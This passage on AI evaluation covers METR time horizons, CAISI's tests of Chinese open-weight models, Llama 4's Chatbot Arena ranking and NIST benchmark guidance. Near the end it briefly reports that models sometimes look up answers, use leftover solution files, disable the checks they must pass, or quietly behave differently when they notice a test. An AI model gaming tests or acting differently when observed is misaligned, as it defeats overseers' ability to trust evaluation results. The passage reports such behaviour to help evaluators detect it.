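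Another approach is to measure how much faster people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a measurement is closer than a time horizon to what a government wants to know, because it covers people and AI working together. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

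METR has also estimated that progress in Anthropic's scores on a benchmark measure called AECI had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain, but gave no decisive evidence. More computing power, for example, could also make scores rise faster. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published version, which leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate.

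### Why the measurements are getting harder

To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models were completing most of the tasks, so the few long tasks that remained had a large effect on the result. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 13 months.

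In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. If a company's safety policy set a threshold at a fixed number of hours, a correction like this could move a model above or below it.

Human times are another problem. According to Faisal, those in the November task set are mostly estimates. Real timings are expensive because two people each attempting 50 tasks of 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. People would also give up on some tasks, and METR's averages leave out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people could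 move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time held up much better, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that if their tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard for AI, every model's horizon shifts in the same direction and the trend hardly changes. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't released.

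Statisticians have also questioned METR's assumption that equal multiples of human time represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that here estimates a task's difficulty from which models complete it. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The assumption held fairly well outside that range, so the criticism applies more to the older models on METR's chart than to recent ones.

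METR has defended its choice of an exponential trend. It compared the data up to March 2025 with a straight line and with a curve that speeds up towards infinity, and the exponential fitted much better than either. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in the data would greatly change where the curve is predicted to level off. That is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but there could still be one.

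METR is more cautious about horizons of months or years. All the tasks in its main collection are self-contained, whereas people usually do months-long work with colleagues. Reasonable ways of choosing longer tasks could also lead to quite different trends. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. In a real thousand-hour task, each step must depend on what the model learned in earlier ones. To know how long such a task takes, METR would have to find people willing to spend about six months on it.

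## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro: checking a claim to match the best models

In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published test results that put its open-weight model V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American models then about two months old. Outsiders could check the claim because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI later that year), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, checked it in April. CAISI (2026) concluded in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

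### Nine tests, three large gaps

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out: the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. In a PortBench task, the model gets a working program that users control by typing commands, and has to rewrite it in another programming language. Hidden test cases check whether the new version works.

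| Test | Domain | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
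| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the bottom six tests, V4 averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%, so DeepSeek's claim looks right. On the top three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%.

This doesn't prove that DeepSeek chose its tests to make V4 look good. It couldn't have run PortBench, for example, because CAISI doesn't share the questions. But a developer can give a misleading impression with accurate numbers. It can run 20 benchmarks and publish only the 12 on which its model does best, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other eight.

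Contamination could also explain some of the gap. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real faults from public software projects, but by 34 points on PortBench. We would expect this pattern if V4 had trained on the public questions. However, the small American model GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores as V4, 73% and 41%. Either both models had seen the public questions or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

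V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult security puzzles. CAISI had seen something similar in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 84% on the science questions of GPQA, close to GPT-5's 87%. But on Cybench, a public security test that requires models to use tools, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. Contamination can't easily explain low scores on public tests, so at least part of the Chinese models' weakness seems to be in carrying out long practical tasks.

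### From right answers to a rating

CAISI combined these scores with item response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, p is 50%. CAISI starts with a record of which models solved which tasks, and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit this record best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty separately, the models don't all have to take the same tests. CAISI's chart of progress over time combines 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

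The difference between two abilities is easiest to understand as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If one divides GPT-5.5's odds by V4's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI puts abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and V4 has 800, so the ratio of their odds is

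10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

The factor of 14 is consistent with scores of 78% and 44% because it applies to individual tasks, and a test mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of task, which V4 solves 95%, 50% and 5% of the time. V4 then scores 50%. The formula gives GPT-5.5 success rates of 99.6%, 93% and 43%, so it scores about 79%. The easy tasks hardly separate the two models because both nearly always succeed.

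Both ratings have a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to 11 to 18 times the odds. Opus 4.6, which was level with V4 in DeepSeek's figures, is rated 999, which gives it about three times V4's odds.

CAISI chose the simplest version of item response theory, partly because it predicts results well. This version assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task, so Opus 4.6 should have three times V4's odds of success in mathematics too, but V4 did slightly better on all three mathematics tests. V4's rating is an average of strong mathematics and weak cyber skills, so the separate scores are more useful to a buyer who needs only one of these.

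CAISI expresses the gap in months by plotting ratings against release dates and fitting one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The American line reaches a given rating about eight months before the Chinese line.

### Why the check is credible

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, so it couldn't drop the ones V4 did well on. It also ran V4 on its own cloud servers, so DeepSeek never received the private questions and couldn't supply a stronger model than the one it had released.

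A tester can easily make a model look bad by installing it wrongly or giving it too little time to reason. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends, with maximum reasoning, and first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also controlled the scaffold and the amount of text each model could process, so that no model had an advantage in resources.

Finally, CAISI published its margins of error. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives them for V4's individual tests as well. On PortBench, the standard error is 5.4 points for V4's score and 2.6 points for GPT-5.5's. The 34-point gap between the two scores is nearly six times the gap's standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gap on GPQA-Diamond is only about twice its standard error.

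### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't check PortBench's questions for mistakes the way researchers checked those in Humanity's Last Exam, although CAISI promised a detailed description of the test in May. Other testers can repeat the seven public benchmarks, but V4 was far behind on only one of those, CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4's score on that test is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the puzzles and used item response theory to fill in the rest.

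The size of the gap depends heavily on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Abstract reasoning has one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counts for as much as all three mathematics tests together. Under these weights, the three tests on which V4 did badly, out of nine, make up half the total. One could defend this choice because the mathematics tests are close to saturation. But a suite with two more science tests and no abstract reasoning puzzles would probably have produced a smaller gap.

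The American government also has an interest in the result. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers export controls on AI chips. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to work with leading American developers, so the centre was comparing its partners with their competitors. In August, Semafor cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side in the AI competition with China. Evidence that Chinese models are well behind would help the White House persuade those countries to side with America.

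CAISI's choice of what to measure reflects these political interests. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (26% in Chinese and 7% in English). Governments may well want to know this, but CAISI's published comparisons don't measure agreement with official American positions.

There is little sign, however, that CAISI distorted its results. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It also found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI calculated this from tasks that both models solved, which is fairer than comparing prices per token (the small units of text for which developers charge). V4's listed price for new input is more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, but its price for output is lower. On these figures, a company with routine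 work might reasonably choose V4 despite the eight-month gap.

### GLM-5.2: half of a claim confirmed

CAISI next applied the method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but CAISI's test results don't support the comparison with Claude. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the spring. On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

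There is evidence besides benchmarks that GLM-5.2 was a good model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI research, reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. The article's author had suspected that models like this couldn't be as good as they looked, but concluded that GLM-5.2 had lived up to the hype. A model can evidently be very useful even when it is half a year behind.

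The tests changed between the two CAISI reports, so comparing the reports doesn't show that China caught up by two months. The July report has no results for ARC-AGI-2, which had hurt V4's rating, and adds a cyber benchmark, ExploitBench. Fixing the tests in advance stops an evaluator from choosing among results within one evaluation, but it doesn't make separate evaluations comparable. On the tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 and V4 mostly scored within each other's margins of error. GLM-5.2 did better on the security puzzles, with 39% to V4's 32%.

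The mathematics scores depend on how the models are prompted. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The five models in the report are all within four points of one another on each mathematics test, so rewording the prompt could change a score more than switching models would.

CAISI's report sets its findings beside Z.ai's own, which also shows what Z.ai left out. Z.ai had published no results on cyber benchmarks, protection against attempts to take over an AI agent, or safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested all three. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A developer's choice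 of benchmarks can therefore hide a category of risk as well as a weak score.

### Kimi K3: a test with fewer safeguards

In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, therefore bases the model's cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and gives the rating a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

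ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. A chart in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* shows that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. Even a small test is enough to show which is ahead when the gap is this large.

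The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. That one success may matter more to a security official than the average, since an attacker can try repeatedly. However, the simulated network lacked the defenders and alarms that real networks usually have.

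The same assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI's report earlier that month had given it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The scores differ by about three times that error, even though the same government centre tested the same model on the same 41 tasks. Differences in how evaluators run a test can evidently add more uncertainty than the published margins include.

### GLM-5.3: level on one test, far behind on another

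Z.ai did publish cyber results for its next model, GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and verifying flaws in source code, it reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* points out, Z.ai reported only 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

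GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is only 0.7 points, so it is fair to call the models level at finding flaws. Even on a test with 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores near 84% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 24-point deficit on ExploitBench is much harder to attribute to chance.

Someone who read only the headlines could have missed this distinction. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) both put a favourable comparison in their titles. Z.ai deserves some credit for publishing the score that undercuts its own claim. Readers got no such warning from the tests DeepSeek selected for V4.

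The settings behind a developer's scores matter too. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the sharing platform Hugging Face, lists three levels of reasoning effort and tells anyone reproducing the benchmark results to keep the highest. A customer who chooses a lower level to save money shouldn't expect the advertised performance.

A later evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute supports the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward. The evaluation, published on 30 October, found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This roughly matches the ExploitBench results, where CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was 21.4% and Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 was 54.4%, although the two organisations may have run the benchmark differently. Z.ai achieved the gain in about two months and, eWeek reports,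 without a new base model.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's capabilities, and used the time to test and strengthen its security controls. The company warned about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could evaluate the model during the delay. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

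Such a warning is also good advertising, since it implies that the model is powerful. But the Japanese results suggest that Z.ai had a real increase in capability to worry about, and the delay put the company at a disadvantage because it competes on open models.

It is less clear whether the two-week delay made anyone safer. Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who run the downloaded weights on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring, and CAISI had warned in July that users can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary measure with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The delay could help defenders who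 used the model during that time to find and repair flaws, but it couldn't stop attackers who were willing to wait.

### How many months behind?

Other estimates of the gap are mostly shorter than CAISI's eight months, but they measure different things. UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, and looks only at cyber abilities. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short, specific tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

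Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, makes the same kind of comparison using Epoch's own index. GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models, matching the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, around the start of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with headlines about GLM-5.3 rivalling Mythos 5. The shortest estimate comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

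Combining these figures can lead to wrong conclusions. CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 about level with the best models of January or February. Together, these estimates imply that GLM-5.3 was no better than GLM-5.2, which contradicts the Japanese test. An official who wants to know whether the gap is closing should follow one organisation's series over time and check that it hasn't changed its tests.

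A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. A model that is 480 rating points behind is eight months behind if the leaders gain 60 points a month, but four months behind if they gain 120. If American progress sped up while the difference in ability stayed the same, journalists would report that China was catching up. Evaluators can prevent this misunderstanding by also giving the gap in rating points.

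For chip export policy, the relevant comparison is between American and Chinese models. The gap between closed and open-weight models from any country is more useful for planning cyber defences, because it indicates how long defenders have before anyone can run a similar model without the developer's controls. Estimates from UK AISI and Epoch AI put that time at four to seven months.

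## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, and official guidance on running benchmarks

CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so it knew it was testing the model customers would get. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models, couldn't be sure of this. Their votes produce a ranking that the industry and the press follow closely. In April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4, ranked second, but people had voted on a different version from the one Meta released.

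### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Only counting wins would be unfair, because a model that happens to face weak opponents would win more often. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each model's rating from who beat whom. On a scale like that of chess ratings, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

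P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the same curve that CAISI used for DeepSeek, except that the opponent is another model instead of a task. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as they have opponents in common.

Chatbot Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, which may not be the correct one. A visitor who asks about a medicine may choose the friendlier reply without checking the dose.

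### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta entered a model on Chatbot Arena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When the public version came out, users noticed that it lacked the ranked model's expressive, emoji-filled style. The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, published more than 2,000 of the site's model comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

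Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena then ranked the released version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The article quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". But LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. A company choosing a chatbot could not have known from the label "experimental" that the model it would get ranked some 30 places lower.

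### Publishing the best of 27

The Llama 4 ranking also had a statistical problem, which would have remained even if Meta had released the version it tested. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under false names and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

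Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, with a true rating of 1,300, and that each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some variants will be lucky and score 1,310, while others will score 1,290. The average will be close to 1,300, but the developer publishes the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the best rating is

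E[best] = R + σ × c(N)

where R is the true rating, σ is the standard deviation of the error and c(N) depends on the number of variants. For 27 variants c is about 2.0, so the developer can expect to publish a rating of 1,320 for a model worth 1,300. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, since c is already 1.5 for ten variants and rises only to 2.25 for 50.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlap and that the difference is statistical noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the better of two scores, which adds nearly 6 points on average when the error is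 10 points.

The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent simulated figures: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of ratings in the simulation arbitrarily. By the formula above, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, both well above the noise in their own experiment. A spread that wide would have to come mostly from real differences between variants, so a developer who picks the best one has found a model that Arena's voters prefer.

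Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new users vote. If a model keeps its old votes and receives the same number of new ones, an 11-point gain falls to about 5 or 6. Arena seems closer to the truth about the size of the bias, but the bias is largest at launch, when journalists write about the ranking. The 17-point gap between the two identical copies was enough to pass four competitors.

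Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address companies' incentives. If companies can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the weaker ones, they have a reason to optimise for the leaderboard, and the public never learns how often they failed.

Frequent testing also gives developers more of the voters' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responds that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. That shows that the tests usually rank models similarly, but not that a model trained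 for one would gain as much on the other.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its own product. Some of the dispute was only about how to categorize models. Arena complained that the paper credited open models with less than 9% of the data instead of 40.9%. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's separate 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

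### What Arena changed

In September 2025, LMArena began marking scores as "preliminary" if a model had been tested anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The mark stays until enough people have voted on the released model.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would probably have prevented the Llama 4 mix-up. A model can appear on the leaderboard only if it is publicly available or due for release within two weeks. If it is not yet released, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

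"The Leaderboard Illusion" made two main proposals for private testing on Chatbot Arena. It recommended a strict limit on the number of variants a developer can test at a time, suggesting three, and publication of every score. Chatbot Arena adopted neither. Developers can still test many variants privately and withdraw those whose scores they don't like, so readers can't tell whether a new model in first place was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

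### Deciding what to test

Official guidance on testing deals with many of the same problems. NIST's January 2026 draft on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, contains nine practices for choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, added advice for outside evaluators. That advice builds on the NIST document, which was then still a draft. Neither document covers rankings based on human votes, but the same reasoning applies to them.

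A city housing office might want a chatbot to tell tenants whether they qualify for rent support. It should first write down why it is testing. To choose between two models, it needs questions they are likely to answer differently. To judge whether either is safe to use without supervision, it should look at the worst mistakes as well as average performance.

Next, the office has to define what it wants to measure, which the network calls the construct. "Knowledge of housing" is too vague to test, but "correctly applying the city's income rules to a household described in plain English" is specific enough, and it makes clear that the result won't cover tenants who write in Spanish. The network also advises evaluators to measure each skill separately. A chatbot might misread a payslip or misapply the income limit, and a single score wouldn't show which mistake it made.

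The office should look for a test only after that. The network recommends surveying public benchmarks, reading some of the questions and checking whether the best models already score near the top. The office should also check how closely each benchmark matches what it needs to measure. A general law exam is related to housing rules but doesn't test them directly, so the office would need evidence that models that do well on the exam also do well on housing rules.

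It may find nothing suitable, and the network's advice doesn't cover building new tests. NIST's August draft on the TEVV-Athlon framework is meant for this situation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations.

### Building a sound baseline

The network says that the baseline itself needs to be statistically robust. The right baseline depends on the decision. The housing office should compare the chatbot with its own caseworkers, who would otherwise answer the questions. It could underrate the chatbot by comparing it with housing lawyers, or overrate it by comparing it with passers-by.

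The caseworkers should answer the same questions as the chatbot, under the same scoring rules, with the reference books they normally use. The office should record how long they take and count the questions they give up on, because leaving out failures changes the meaning of a baseline, as it did for the ARC-AGI-3 games and METR's task times.

The number of people tested matters too. Suppose ten caseworkers score 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is 12/√10, or 3.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8.6 points after the usual correction for a small sample. If the chatbot scores 80%, the office can't conclude that it is better than the caseworkers. This is often the most important check to make on a headline claiming that a model "beats human experts".

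### Running the test fairly

The network advises testers to tune prompts on most of the questions and keep only 20–30% for the final score, which makes that score less precise. If the office has 200 questions and keeps 50 for the final score, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, twice as large as with all 200. The network says in a footnote that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A tester with a small set would do better to tune on a handful of questions and keep the rest for the final score.

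The network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, with the same rubric and grader. Prompts and settings may differ between models in a fair comparison if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

The office should also check that it is testing the right model and that the model is working properly. The same model can perform noticeably differently depending on which company hosts it, for example because one host has compressed it to save money. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the version, the host and all settings, and to check early results against the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

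High scores need checking too. Models sometimes search for the answers online, find solution files left on the test computer, or disable the checks they are supposed to pass. Reading the transcripts can reveal behavior that an average score doesn't show. Some models also behave differently when they notice signs of a test, and may do so without mentioning it.

The network also asks testers to record the settings they tried and rejected. It regards preregistration, in which testers fix their plan before collecting results, as best practice. These are the closest official equivalents to publishing all 27 variants. A record of rejected settings lets readers tell a first-attempt result from one selected from many attempts.

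### These questions, or questions like them?

Any test report should probably start with its margin of error, which depends on the kind of accuracy being measured. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The housing office cares about generalised accuracy, because tenants won't ask the 200 questions on its list.

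The simple formula for the standard error works for generalised accuracy. It gives a score of 80% on 200 questions a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions, so the office would need 800 to reduce it to 2.8 points.

For benchmark accuracy, the same formula usually gives too wide a margin. If a model always gets the same 160 of 200 questions right, its accuracy on this test is exactly 80%, and running the test again would give the same score. Its accuracy on new questions is still uncertain by 5.5 points, because a different set of 200 might have contained more of the kind it gets wrong.

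Most models are somewhere in between. Suppose one always answers 120 of the questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 80. It averages 80% again, with these margins:

| What the office wants to know | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | ±4.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Accuracy on questions like them | ±5.5 points | ±3.7 points |

Repeating the test averages out the luck in a model's answers but not the luck in the choice of questions, so the second margin would stay at about 3.4 points even with unlimited runs. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they would differ on new questions. NIST found this for some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond.

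The more precise statistical models in NIST's report rely on more assumptions than the simple formula, but they show differences that an average hides. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin questions, their results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another.

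All of these margins are valid only if the test questions are a fair sample of the ones people will ask. If the office's staff wrote the questions from the cases they remember best, no formula will correct for the cases they forgot.

### Measuring how much AI helps people

An uplift study measures how much AI helps people with a task by comparing those who have it with those who have only their usual tools, such as a search engine. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft on such studies, SP 2400-801, and invited comments until 22 February. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI", apparently for "super intelligence", which NIST now lists among its topics. The draft addresses a gap in the network's July advice, which left out uplift studies.

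These studies need many participants. Suppose a security agency randomly gives 40 people an AI model and another 40 a search engine, and asks them all to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. If 50% of the AI group and 30% of the search group succeed, the uplift is 20 points. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 10.7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 21 points. The true uplift could be close to zero or around 40 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin would fall to under 7 points, but finding 800 people with the right background would take months, and by then developers would probably have released a stronger model.

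This is a good reason to use benchmarks for frequent checks and uplift studies for the most important decisions. A benchmark can quickly show that a new model is much better, and the agency can then decide whether to run an uplift study, which is more expensive.

### Blind data at NIST

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which started in July 2026, keeps the test questions from developers altogether. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation can supply a private dataset and a task, and developers can submit models for testing on it. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. A hospital could learn how leading models handle its scans without releasing the scans or setting up its own test.

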